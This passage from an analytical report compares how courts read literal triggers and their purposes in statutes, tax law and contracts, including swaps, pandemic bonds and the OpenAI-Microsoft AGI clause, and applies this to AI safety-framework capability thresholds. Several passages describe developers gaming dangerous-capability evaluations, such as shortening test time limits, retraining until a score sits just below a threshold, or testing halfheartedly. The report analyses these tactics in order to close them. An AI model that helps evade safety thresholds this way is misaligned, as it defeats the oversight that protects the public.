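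Roberts also predicted that without the credits, healthy people would drop their insurance, premiums would rise, and more people would drop out. In 1993, Washington State had required insurers to accept everyone without adopting the other two reforms. Premiums rose 78% in three years. Of the 19 private insurers in the state, all but two had pulled out by 1999, and those two had said they would follow. Congress had written the act to avoid this outcome. In *Justice Scalia's King v Burwell Dissent Degrades His Textualist "Brand"* (2015), the law professor Michael Dorf found this reasoning persuasive.

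Scalia's dissent is hard to dismiss, though. The phrase "established by the State" appeared seven times in provisions connected with the credits, while other provisions referred only to an "Exchange". Congress had specified that a territory with an exchange would count as a state for some purposes, but had included nothing similar for the federal government. Scalia also argued that the act had more than one purpose. It was also meant to encourage states to run their own exchanges, and they would have had a strong reason to do so if their residents could not otherwise get credits. If the results were as terrible as Roberts predicted, most states would have acted to avoid them, and if they did not, Congress could change the law.

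Roberts's purposive reading preserved the subsidies for millions of people, but it also imposed a duty on four people who had hoped to avoid it. He refused to defer to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), even though he agreed with its conclusion. He wrote that the question was too important to assume that Congress had left it to an agency with no expertise in health insurance.

### Tax rules and artificial transactions

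Tax cases are the nearest legal analogue to capability thresholds, because taxpayers often read a rule and then design a transaction to fit it. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a new company, had the shares moved into it, dissolved it six days after creating it, and took the shares and sold them. American law did not tax distributions made in a "reorganization", which it defined as a transfer of assets between companies under the same control, and Gregory had satisfied every word of that definition.

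In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Evelyn Gregory owed tax because creating a company only to dissolve it was not what the statute meant by a "reorganization". The Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and it did not hold her motive against her. Judge Learned Hand had reached the same result in the appeals court, writing that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Justice Kavanaugh quoted that line in his *Bostock* dissent. Even a textualist can accept *Gregory*, by treating it as a careful reading of the word "reorganization".

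British judges were more tolerant at first. The Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff annual payments, on the understanding that they would not claim most of their wages. He could deduct the payments from his taxable income, but not wages. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with him in a decision reported in 1936. Lord Tomlin wrote that every man is entitled to arrange his affairs to pay less tax, and warned against replacing law with a "crooked cord of discretion".

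The same court took a different approach in *Ramsay*, reported in 1982. A company with a taxable gain from selling a farm bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It made two loans and moved the interest from one to the other, which created a large, supposedly tax-free gain and a large, supposedly deductible loss. Apart from the fees, the company ended up about where it had started. The judges considered the steps together rather than separately, and found that they had produced no real loss of the kind the tax law dealt with.

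*Ramsay* did not overrule *Westminster*, and later judges described it as ordinary purposive interpretation applied to a realistic view of the facts. Tax advisers adapted to the decision. In a 2004 case, a scheme's designers had included a small chance that it would fail, so that its steps would not look pre-planned. The House of Lords disregarded that chance because it had no commercial purpose.

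American courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, but disagreed about what it required. Congress settled part of the dispute in 2010 by requiring a transaction to pass two tests where the doctrine is relevant. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax purpose for it. A taxpayer who fails either test faces a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the transaction was not adequately disclosed, and good faith is no defense. But Congress left courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant, which is often the hardest question.

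### How an anti-avoidance test works

The European Court of Justice set out a similar test in *Halifax* (2006). Halifax, a British bank, was building call centres. Most banking services are exempt from value added tax, so the bank could recover less than 5% of the tax it paid on construction. It therefore passed the work through a chain of subsidiaries that could recover all of the tax.

A court applying this test begins with the rule's wording. If the arrangement fails to meet its literal conditions, the taxpayer loses and the court needs no special doctrine. The *Halifax* transactions met those conditions because the subsidiaries really had bought and sold building services. The court then works out why the rule exists. The rule in *Halifax* lets businesses recover value added tax so that it does not burden their taxable sales, and exempt businesses normally cannot recover it. Next, the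 court asks whether the advantage would defeat that purpose, as full recovery by a mostly exempt bank would.

Because an ordinary transaction can produce a harmful result by accident, the court also asks whether the arrangement's essential aim was to obtain the advantage. It judges this from objective evidence, such as artificial steps and links between the parties. If the result is harmful and the advantage was the essential aim, the court applies the ordinary rule to the facts as they would have been without the abusive steps. In *Halifax*, it left the final decision on the evidence to the national court.

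The same steps would apply to the developer in the earlier example, whose model scored 48, below the threshold of 60, because the software stopped each exercise after ten minutes. The words do not require a misuse filter, but releasing the model without one would defeat their purpose. An outside reader would look at how the developer chose the time limit. If earlier models had two hours and the developer cut the limit just after an alarming trial run, the reader could disregard the new limit and use the score from a two-hour test. If every model had always had ten minutes, the developer probably made an honest mistake. A filter would still be a good idea, but this doctrine would not require it. The case for one would have to rest on ordinary purposive reading or on an amendment.

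*Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), by the tax scholar David Weisbach, makes a well-known case for such tests. In Kaplow's account, lawmakers can often ignore rare cases because writing rules for them costs more than it saves. Weisbach pointed out that in tax law, rare cases do not stay rare. If a rule gives the wrong result for one strange transaction in 10,000, advisers will find that transaction and sell it widely. Lawmakers who rely only on rules must anticipate every oddity or keep adding patches, and each patch creates new boundaries to exploit. If they also have a general anti-avoidance standard, they can keep the rules simple.

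This argument applies at least as well to safety tests. A flaw that would affect few models by accident can affect every model whose developer knows about it, because developers can exploit it deliberately. Carmakers did this with emissions tests when they fitted "defeat devices" that kept engines clean only during testing.

The main objection to purposive reading is that people should be able to know what they owe before they act. An official who can look past the words may use that power against an unusual but honest business. The purpose of a tax law can also be hard to identify, since governments offer some tax breaks to change behaviour, and a person who saves for retirement only to get a tax break is doing what the government hoped. Weisbach was less troubled by the uncertainty, because it falls mostly on people who operate close to the legal limit and because tax planning produces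 little of value to anyone else. That reply is weaker for AI developers, because a company testing near a threshold may be doing useful work, and uncertainty could delay a beneficial model as well as a dangerous one.

In 2013 Britain tried a compromise, a general anti-abuse rule that covers only tax arrangements nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Tax officials must ask an independent panel for an opinion before they can use it. The rule therefore misses much clever avoidance, but a taxpayer who keeps some distance from that limit has little to fear from it.

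### Fair notice, lenity and fixed numbers

Courts are most reluctant to go beyond a statute's words to serve its purpose when the statute imposes punishment. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to cross state lines, and prosecutors charged him under a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles. Although the law's purpose plainly fitted the case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that "vehicle", in everyday speech, meant something that moves on land, and that people deserve fair warning of what is criminal. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

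The rule of lenity, which resolves real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, serves the same aim. Ginsburg would have used it in *Yates* if any doubt had remained. She also thought Yates had little reason to expect a serious criminal charge, especially since regulators had cut the minimum length for grouper to 18 inches before prosecutors charged him, and none of his fish was shorter than that.

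In *Halifax*, the European court handled fair notice differently. It let tax authorities recover the money but not add a penalty, because a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. An AI regulator could likewise use a rule's purpose to require a safeguard from now on, but fine developers only for breaking the rule's literal words. Developers who had acted honestly would lose little, and no developer could treat a gap in the wording as permanent permission.

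Courts depart from literal meaning less readily for numbers and dates than for other words. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required a family to file a yearly notice "prior to December 31" to keep its mining claims, which had produced gravel and building materials worth millions of dollars. The family filed on 31 December, after a government office had reportedly advised that this was in time. Congress almost certainly meant the end of the year, as Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent, but the majority held that the family had lost its claims. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that any deadline is harsh to people who just miss it, but that a court that excused a filing one day late would have no principled way to refuse one two days late.

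*Locke* and *King* both involved a phrase that Congress probably chose badly. Reading the deadline literally in *Locke* defeated one family's claims but left the filing system working, whereas a literal reading in *King* threatened the whole insurance scheme. The rest of the health law also gave Roberts some textual support for departing from the phrase, but nothing comparable supported reading December 30 as December 31 in *Locke*. A court would probably treat a threshold of 60 exercises much as the Court treated that date, even for a model that scored 59, unless it found evidence that somebody had arranged the score.

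### How European courts use purpose

American judges now usually begin with ordinary meaning and stop there if it is clear. The EU's judges routinely consider a law's objective as well. In *CILFIT* (1982), a dispute over health inspection charges on imported wool, the European Court of Justice explained that EU laws exist in several equally authentic language versions, and that legal terms may not mean the same thing in EU law as in national law. A court must therefore compare the language versions and read each provision in its context, in light of EU law as a whole and its objectives. EU laws today have two dozen official wordings, so a dictionary is of limited help. They also open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain their aims, which give judges an official statement of purpose.

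This method can add duties that the text does not state. An EU regulation on air travel gave passengers compensation for cancelled flights, but for delayed flights its text provided only help such as meals, hotel rooms and, after five hours, a refund. In *Sturgeon* (2009), the Court held that passengers who arrived at least three hours late could also claim compensation, because they lost about as much time as passengers on cancelled flights and the regulation aimed to protect them. Airlines objected that the judges had created a threshold the legislators had not, but the Court confirmed its decision in 2012.

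The Court also recognises legal certainty as a limit on purposive reading, and has held in other cases that purpose cannot deprive clear and precise wording of its effect. Critics found that hard to reconcile with *Sturgeon*. Still, a developer subject to the EU's AI Act should expect judges to consider a trigger's purpose even when its wording looks plain.

### What carries over to AI triggers

For forty years, American courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they can still learn from an agency's expertise. Congress can also explicitly authorise an agency to define a term. If a federal AI law used the term "catastrophic capability" without authorising an agency to define it,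 judges would ultimately decide what it meant, which could take years.

Most companies' voluntary thresholds have no independent judge to interpret them. In the cases above, each side had to answer an opponent before a court that did not stand to profit from the result. The justices still disagreed, splitting five to four over whether a fish was a "tangible object" under the statute. A developer's internal committee hears no opponent unless the company appoints one. Whenever a threshold threatened an important product, the committee could repeat Roberts's argument that a literal reading would ruin the whole scheme. If experienced judges can describe the purpose of one short phrase in two plausible ways, a company can probably find a description of its threshold's purpose that suits its interests.

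Judges have less need to stretch a law when the legislature can amend it. Holmes could leave aeroplanes out of the vehicle law partly because Congress could add them, although Congress took fourteen years to do so. A developer can rewrite its policy in days. This strengthens Scalia's argument for leaving repairs to the people who write the rules, because a company that thinks its threshold is wrong can amend it openly and has little excuse for reinterpreting it. But easy amendment also makes a literal reading less protective. Unlike the Lockes, who could not change their filing date, a company can change a threshold it dislikes before the next test.

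Lenity carries over to AI laws that impose fines or criminal penalties, but it has little place in reading a developer's own policy. The company chose the words and could have made them clear, so it can't complain of unfair surprise when outsiders resolve a doubt against it. The anti-avoidance test transfers better. Under that test, honest developers are held to the words as written, and purpose is used only to restore a duty that someone has contrived to avoid.

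The weakness of using the tax courts' test for AI models is timing. Tax courts usually rule years after a transaction, when they can still recover the money with interest, but someone would have to apply the test to a dangerous model before its release.

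## How contracts with triggers have been read and exploited

Unlike most people bound by a statute, the parties to a contract agreed to its wording. Many contracts also contain triggers. For example, an insurer pays if a storm reaches a stated wind speed, or the buyer of a company pays extra if its new drug wins approval. When the wording of such a clause stops matching its purpose, someone usually stands to lose a lot of money and has a lawyer to dispute it, so the ways triggers go wrong are well documented.

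### Plain meaning and context

In 1986 W.W.W. Associates agreed to buy two acres on Long Island from the Giancontieri family. A lawsuit over the land was pending, and either side could cancel if it had not ended by 1 June 1987. The lawsuit was still pending then, and the sellers cancelled. The buyer wanted to go ahead and offered evidence that the clause was meant only for its own protection. In 1990 New York's highest court refused to consider that evidence, because the contract was complete and its words were clear. The buyer had also heard, second-hand, that the sellers were neglecting the lawsuit so that they could cancel and resell at a higher price. The court thought this evidence too weak to justify a trial.

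Britain's Supreme Court was just as strict in *Arnold v Britton* (2015). Some leases on holiday chalets in Wales set a yearly service charge of £90 that rose by 10% a year, presumably because inflation was high when the parties signed them. By 2072 each tenant would owe more than £550,000 a year for services such as mowing grass. Four of the five judges enforced the clause as written. Lord Neuberger wrote that a court should not rewrite a clause because it has turned out badly for one side.

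Other courts start from context. In *Pacific Gas v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), a contractor had promised to cover any "injury to property" connected with its work on a steam turbine, and then damaged the turbine. The contractor wanted to prove that both sides had meant only other people's property. California's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have heard the evidence, because the words could reasonably have that meaning. The House of Lords went further in *Investors Compensation Scheme* (1998). Investors had signed over their legal claims but kept "any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" against a building society. Lord Hoffmann in effect moved a bracket, reading the clause as keeping only claims for rescission, meaning the cancellation of their mortgages, because the deal made no sense if the clause was read literally.

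In *Wood v Capita* (2017), Lord Hodge described the two approaches as tools that a judge uses together, giving more weight to the text when skilled lawyers drafted a detailed contract and more to the context when the document is short or informal. Capita had bought an insurance broker from a seller who promised to cover losses from mis-selling that arose out of "claims or complaints" to the regulator. The broker had misled customers, but its own staff discovered this and the company reported itself. No customer had complained, so the seller owed nothing under that clause. A developer's promise to apply safeguards if "external testers" find a dangerous capability would have the same gap if its own engineers found the capability first.

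Even judges who favour context disregard what one party privately had in mind. Lord Hoffmann read a contract as a reasonable person would with the background knowledge available to both sides, and he excluded their negotiations and private intentions. Applied to a safety framework, his test would admit published research on what security engineers call a "hardened" system but exclude an executive's later recollection of what the company had meant. A developer that wants to use purpose to narrow its own threshold would therefore get less help from the contextual approach than it might expect.

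### Good faith and doubtful wording

American contracts carry an implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, explained the Delaware version, which matters because so many large American companies are registered there. If a contract gives one party discretion over something central, that party must use it honestly and reasonably. In one old case, an underwriter could cancel a deal whenever market conditions made it inadvisable in the underwriter's "absolute judgment", and the court still required the judgment to be sincere. Courts can also use the duty to fill a gap exposed by an unforeseeable event, but not to contradict the contract's words or add a protection that the parties could easily have written in themselves.

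If this duty applied to OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company would breach it by reaching an insincere conclusion, but not a merely mistaken one. McCarthy Tétrault's *Good Faith in M&A Deals at the Supreme Court of Delaware* notes that Canadian courts have been developing duties to perform contracts honestly and to exercise discretion reasonably. English law has no general duty of good faith, but courts there restrain irrational uses of discretion.

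Courts also read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it if other methods of interpretation don't settle its meaning, a rule lawyers call *contra proferentem*. The rule matters most for insurance policies and other forms that customers cannot negotiate, and least for contracts between big companies whose lawyers drafted the text together. A safety framework is an extreme case of one-sided drafting. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, the company answered that its framework's wording was ambiguous, which would have counted against it under this rule.

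Interpreting unclear wording against the drafter is a mild form of one-way purposive reading. It can add duties only where the wording is unclear, so it would help with a phrase like "many critical systems" but not with a score of 59 when the threshold is 60. A drafter can also avoid it by openly reserving the right to decide.

### Is a safety framework a contract?

A developer's framework is probably not a contract with the public. A promise normally becomes a contract only if somebody accepts it and gives something in return. A promise published to the world can meet that test. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza despite using its product as directed. A Mrs Carlill used it, caught influenza and won the £100, because she had accepted the offer by doing what the advertisement asked. A developer's framework doesn't ask the public to do anything,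 so a stranger harmed by an AI model would struggle to show that they had accepted an offer. Customers or investors would have a better claim if their own agreements referred to the framework.

Employment policies are a closer match, since the employer writes, interprets and amends them. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, although no such change had occurred, and former managers sued. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that such a policy could form part of a contract but sided with the company. It held that an employer could withdraw the policy after a reasonable time if it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits employees had already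 earned.

A developer that wanted to drop a threshold would be in an even stronger position, because most of the people the threshold protects have no contract with the developer. The *Asmus* conditions would still be worth copying, because a rule that amendments take effect only after notice, and never for a model already in testing, would stop a company from rewriting a threshold after seeing an awkward test result.

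### Defaults made to order

A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if the company suffers a "credit event", such as failing to make a payment by the end of the grace period. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt. Committees of banks and investment firms decide whether an event has occurred, and an auction of the company's bonds usually sets the payout. If the bonds fetch 53 cents on the euro, €30 million of cover pays about €14 million.

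In 2013 Codere, a Spanish gambling company, could not repay its debts. GSO, a unit of the investment firm Blackstone, lent Codere money on terms that led it to pay some interest two days late. Ruhle, Childs and Miecamp (2013) reported in *Blackstone Unit Wins in No-Lose Codere Trade* that the late payment triggered swaps GSO held, which covered €25 million to €30 million of Codere's debt. *A bondholder finds a sneaky way to trigger insurance against default* (2018) reported that the loan was for $100 million and the swaps paid about €14 million.

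The public record of the decision, Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Codere Finance (Luxembourg) S.A* (2013), shows that the committee for Europe considered Codere's press release and agreed that a failure to pay had occurred. The loan terms and the size of GSO's position come from people who spoke anonymously to reporters, but Blackstone didn't deny profiting. After the comedian Jon Stewart mocked the deal on television, Blackstone said in a statement printed in Fortune's *Blackstone responds to Jon Stewart* (2013) that the losers were sophisticated hedge funds gambling on when Codere would default. Codere had obtained cash that it badly needed, and other creditors had received their interest.

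That defence has some force, since the swap sellers were professionals who had agreed to the definition. But the definition existed to identify borrowers in trouble, and lenders now knew they could pay a borrower to satisfy it. Kramer Levin's *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies* (2018) explains why this was cheap. A missed payment of $1 million was enough to trigger most swaps, and a company could miss a payment that small without setting off defaults on its other debts.

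Hovnanian, an American housebuilder, took the idea further in 2018. In return for cheap refinancing from GSO, it agreed to skip an interest payment on bonds that its own subsidiary had bought, so nobody outside the group would have gone unpaid. The subsidiary's $26 million of bonds paid 8% a year, making the half-yearly interest $1.04 million, just above the minimum. The refinancing also created new long-dated bonds with low interest, which would fetch a poor price at auction and so increase the payout on the swaps.

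Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued. A federal judge refused to block the deal because money could compensate Solus later if it won. In April the federal derivatives regulator warned that manufactured credit events might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May, but GSO and Solus settled at the end of the month. Hovnanian then paid within the grace period, so no committee had to rule on whether the scheme worked.

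In 2019 ISDA, the trade association that publishes the standard swap terms, changed the definition. A missed payment now counts only if it results from, or results in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. ISDA also published guidance to help the committees apply the change. It kept the precise trigger and added a standard based on the trigger's purpose, much as tax authorities do with anti-avoidance rules. The change narrowed the sellers' duty to pay, but ISDA made it openly, after consulting the market, and published a protocol that let parties apply it to their existing swaps. The new definition would probably exclude a payment that a solvent company skips to its own subsidiary. *Codere* would be a harder case, because that company was in serious trouble and its lender had only chosen the date of the missed payment.

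With safety thresholds, developers are more likely to try to keep a trigger from being met than to set it off deliberately, because they gain when it isn't met, as a swap seller does. Late in 2014 the American retailer RadioShack was close to bankruptcy, and the press reported that some of the lenders funding it had sold swaps on its debt that would soon expire. The 2019 change didn't deal with such rescues. Any committee would find them hard to deal with, since a loan that postpones a default may both help the company and let the lender avoid paying on a swap. It is similarly hard to judge a developer that retrains a model until it scores just below a threshold, because the retraining may have made the model safer or only worse at the test.

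### Pandemic bonds that paid late

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to fund the response to epidemics in poor countries. Together with related swaps, the bonds provided $425 million of cover. Investors received high interest, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions in the prospectus. The Bank had set up the scheme to get money to governments early, after help came late in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014.

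The conditions didn't suit that aim. For a coronavirus, investors would lose money only if cases and deaths passed set minimums, the disease had spread beyond one country, the outbreak was still growing and at least twelve weeks had passed since it began. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the twelve-week rule meant the bonds could not pay before late March. An outside firm then had to check the growth condition, and it did not confirm that the condition was met until mid-April, when the world had recorded more than two million cases. The scheme released about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each.

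Earlier, the bonds had paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 onwards, because the disease never killed the required twenty people in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds' design served investors better than countries at risk. The Bank later dropped its plans for a second issue.

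Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes how catastrophe bonds, which spread the risk of hurricanes and similar disasters, moved towards measurable triggers such as wind speed at a specific place after vague ones had led to bitter disputes. One of those disputes lasted five years. Investors might also refuse to take part, or charge more, if officials could declare an emergency at their discretion. Measurable triggers make it easy to tell whether money is due, which leaves little to argue about in court. But even if nobody cheats, they don't ensure that the money arrives when somebody needs it.

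The firm doing the calculation had no power to interpret the conditions by their purpose. A purposive reading would have increased the investors' losses and helped the countries. A safety framework should be most careful not to copy the twelve-week wait. Requiring several rounds of confirmation before a threshold counts as crossed reduces false alarms, but a developer could release the model, or use it widely inside the company, before the last round is finished. In an epidemic, an unnecessary early payment is also easier to tolerate than a late one, and much the same is true of safeguards for a model that may be dangerous.

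### A milestone with the wrong approval in it

Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. The largest regulatory payment, $400 million, depended on Auris's iPlatform robot obtaining a "510(k) premarket notification" for two kinds of abdominal operation by the end of 2021. The 510(k) is the Food and Drug Administration's route for devices that closely resemble one already on the market. A few months after the deal closed, the agency told the companies that robots as new as iPlatform would have to use a different route, called De Novo. Johnson & Johnson eventually shelved the robot and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

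The former owners of Auris sued through a representative, Fortis Advisors. They could rely on more than the milestones, because the contract also required Johnson & Johnson to make the efforts it usually made for a "priority" device. It forbade the company to act with the intention of avoiding a payment, or to count the cost of a payment in its business decisions. Will (2024), in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, found that the company had broken these promises almost immediately. Johnson & Johnson made iPlatform compete against its own robot, Verb, which stopped progress towards the milestones, and then merged the two projects. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separately, the finance chief replied that the figure improved once one considered what would happen to the contingent payments.

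Vice Chancellor Lori Will also held that the duty of good faith required Johnson & Johnson to seek De Novo approval for the first milestone. This purposive reading added a duty. Both sides had wanted permission to sell the robot, and the company's own staff expected the new route to take only about sixty days longer, well within the five months of slack in the schedule. She set damages for each milestone at its value multiplied by the chance of success that the parties had expected, so the first was worth 75% of $400 million, or $300 million. Five others, with a combined value of $750 million and an 80% chance of success, added $600 million.

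In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on the first milestone. LeGrow wrote that the parties had tied every regulatory payment to a 510(k) clearance, when they could have added "or any successor or alternative pathway". The De Novo route already existed when they signed, and the FDA had warned Auris in October 2018 that it was unclear whether 510(k) was appropriate for the robot. The change was unlikely but foreseeable, so the contract had no gap that the implied duty of good faith could fill.

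But the court upheld the damages for the later milestones, for which a 510(k) clearance was still possible. Once iPlatform had De Novo approval for one operation, it could serve as the existing device that later applications were compared with. The promise to make priority efforts therefore required Johnson & Johnson to seek De Novo approval anyway, as a step towards the other payments. The company did not have to pay the $300 million. The final judgment after the appeal, which included damages for fraud over a separate milestone, was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the former owners.

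The narrow trigger failed when the regulator changed the approval process, but the sellers still recovered most of the money under the contract's broader promises. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) passes on lawyers' advice that a contract should state what happens if a regulator drops or replaces the named approval. AI developers need that advice more than drug companies do, because benchmarks go out of date much faster than approval routes. If a threshold names a benchmark that testers later retire, a literal reader could conclude that no model can ever cross the threshold.

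A framework could also borrow the promise about effort. Most if-then commitments describe what follows if a capability appears, so a developer can test halfheartedly, and perhaps miss the capability, without breaking the literal commitment. A promise to look as hard as the company does when showing off a model's abilities would be a standard, so its application would be uncertain. But the Delaware courts applied a similar one by comparing Johnson & Johnson's treatment of the robot in dispute with its treatment of Velys, another robot that it did regard as a priority. The courts had 78 days of depositions and more than 6,000 exhibits, and outsiders judging a framework usually lack that kind of evidence.

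### The AGI clause

The best-known contract triggered by an AI capability is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed its technology only up to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it wanted to keep AGI for the benefit of humanity. The contract, which later became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

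This definition is hard to apply to any real system because the parties would have to agree on which work counts, how to value it and whether a model must actually do the work or only be capable of it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature announcement. Declaring that the trigger had been met could free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, so it had an incentive to read its own model's abilities generously, the opposite of a developer's incentive under a safety threshold.

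In an undisclosed 2023 agreement, the companies reportedly defined AGI by a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on the agreement by the news site The Information. According to that report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information based this on documents that OpenAI had given investors. Unlike the 2019 definition, which anyone can now check against a court exhibit, the profit test is known only through that reporting.

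Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for it. A dull system could meet the threshold because it supported a huge advertising business, while a brilliant one might miss it because its owner gave it away. The reported wording also still requires judgment, since somebody would have to decide whether a system was *able* to earn $100 billion before it had done so. The threshold did serve a commercial purpose, because investors would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them what they were owed. That is a sensible aim for an investor, but it has little to do with keeping AGI under a charity's control.

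In 2025 Microsoft withheld its approval for OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reportedly because it wanted the clause removed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. That October the companies announced a compromise in which OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI stated that its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI, while Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. Under this arrangement OpenAI no longer judged its own case, but the experts still had to apply the contract's definition of AGI, which the companies said in February 2026 had not changed.

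The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft used very different tests for AGI. Reuters reports that Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", whereas Satya Nadella had suggested waiting for the world economy to grow by 10%. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue at the time, so a panel choosing between those views would have been deciding which company got billions of dollars.

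In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement contains no mention of AGI. Willison inferred from the new payment terms that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone. That is very likely right for the payments and the licence. The companies have not said whether other terms that used the definition of AGI survive, such as the October limits on the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology.

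The pandemic bonds and the first Auris milestone failed because their triggers were too literal, and the people applying them could not correct an obvious mismatch. The AGI clause was too open to interpretation. Each side could imagine the other using it opportunistically, and the dispute held up a restructuring before anybody had tried to invoke the clause. Microsoft could insist on changes because OpenAI needed its consent, just as swap traders could press for a new definition before they sold more cover. People exposed to a dangerous model have no similar leverage over its developer. A safety framework also cannot replace the capability with a date, as OpenAI and Microsoft finally did, because although a company can schedule its tests by the calendar, its safeguards have to be ready when the capability arrives.

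## Experiments on how people read and exploit rules

Court cases are unrepresentative of how people read rules, because judges have legal training and the parties usually have a lot at stake. Researchers have put simpler versions of the same conflicts to students, online volunteers, lawyers and chief financial officers. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short invented stories about someone who may have broken a rule. A smaller number, mostly from accounting, test people who have a reason to want a particular answer.

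### Dogs, shoes and toy cars

In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) used four surveys to examine the argument between Hart and Fuller. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one annoys the customers. Almost everyone (96%) thought another badly behaved dog would break the rule, and 90% thought the same of a dog so quiet it could pass for a toy. Only 27% thought a robot dog would break it, though the volunteers rated the robot almost as much of a nuisance as the badly behaved dog. Opinion on a guide dog was split nearly evenly.

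The second survey, of 200 people, separated words from purpose more carefully. One of its four rules bans shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. A guest who tries on brand-new shoes indoors breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a guest who walks in barefoot after crossing a muddy garden defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. Across the four rules, about 62% of answers treated breaking only the wording as a violation, compared with 22% for defeating only the purpose. The park rule was the only exception, probably because its harmless "vehicle" was a toy car, which most people didn't consider a car.

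If those percentages carried over to AI, only about one person in five would say that a developer broke its promise by releasing the hospital-hacking model that scored 48 on a test with a threshold of 60. About three in five would say the same about releasing the harmless model that had memorised the answers. A one-way purposive reading counts both releases as breaches, so most people would probably not assume that reading unless the framework stated it.

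A rule's wording mattered less in unclear cases. In the third survey, 175 people read 24 borderline stories, such as one about a driver who dictates a text message where the law forbids texting at the wheel. Separate groups rated whether each character had broken the rule, done what its words forbade, or deserved moral blame. Ratings of rule-breaking correlated about equally with ratings of violating the wording (0.55) and of blame (0.61). Phrases like "many critical systems" will produce borderline cases, and readers are likely to settle them partly by how bad the outcome seems.

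In the fourth survey, of 364 people, the preference for a rule's words over its purpose depended on whether the researchers also asked about moral blame. Without that question, people gave breaches of only the words and breaches of only the purpose almost the same rating, about 3.5 on a seven-point scale of agreement that the character broke the rule. With the question added, the rating for breaking only the words rose to 4.6, while the rating for breaking only the purpose did not change. Perhaps people use the question about the rule to express approval or disapproval unless they can do so elsewhere. A safety committee could take a simple precaution against this by recording separate answers to whether a model meets the threshold's words and whether the model is dangerous, though nobody in these surveys was making that kind of decision.

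Struchiner and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, and many had studied law. They didn't check that the breaches of wording were as serious as the breaches of purpose, so part of the gap between 62% and 22% could come from the choice of stories.

### Breaking a rule and deserving a penalty

People can think that someone broke a rule without wanting to punish them. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 81 American adults to imagine driving at either 57 or 87 miles an hour under a safety limit of 55. Three-quarters of the 57 mph group thought that their speed was illegal, but none of them thought they should get a ticket. In the 87 mph group, 88% thought they should get one.

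That result might only mean that people forgive small breaches, so the next study used a rule against parking "upon or across the line". 52% of participants accepted that they deserved a ticket when a photograph showed the car sticking out towards a wall, compared with 97% when it stuck out into a neighbouring space.

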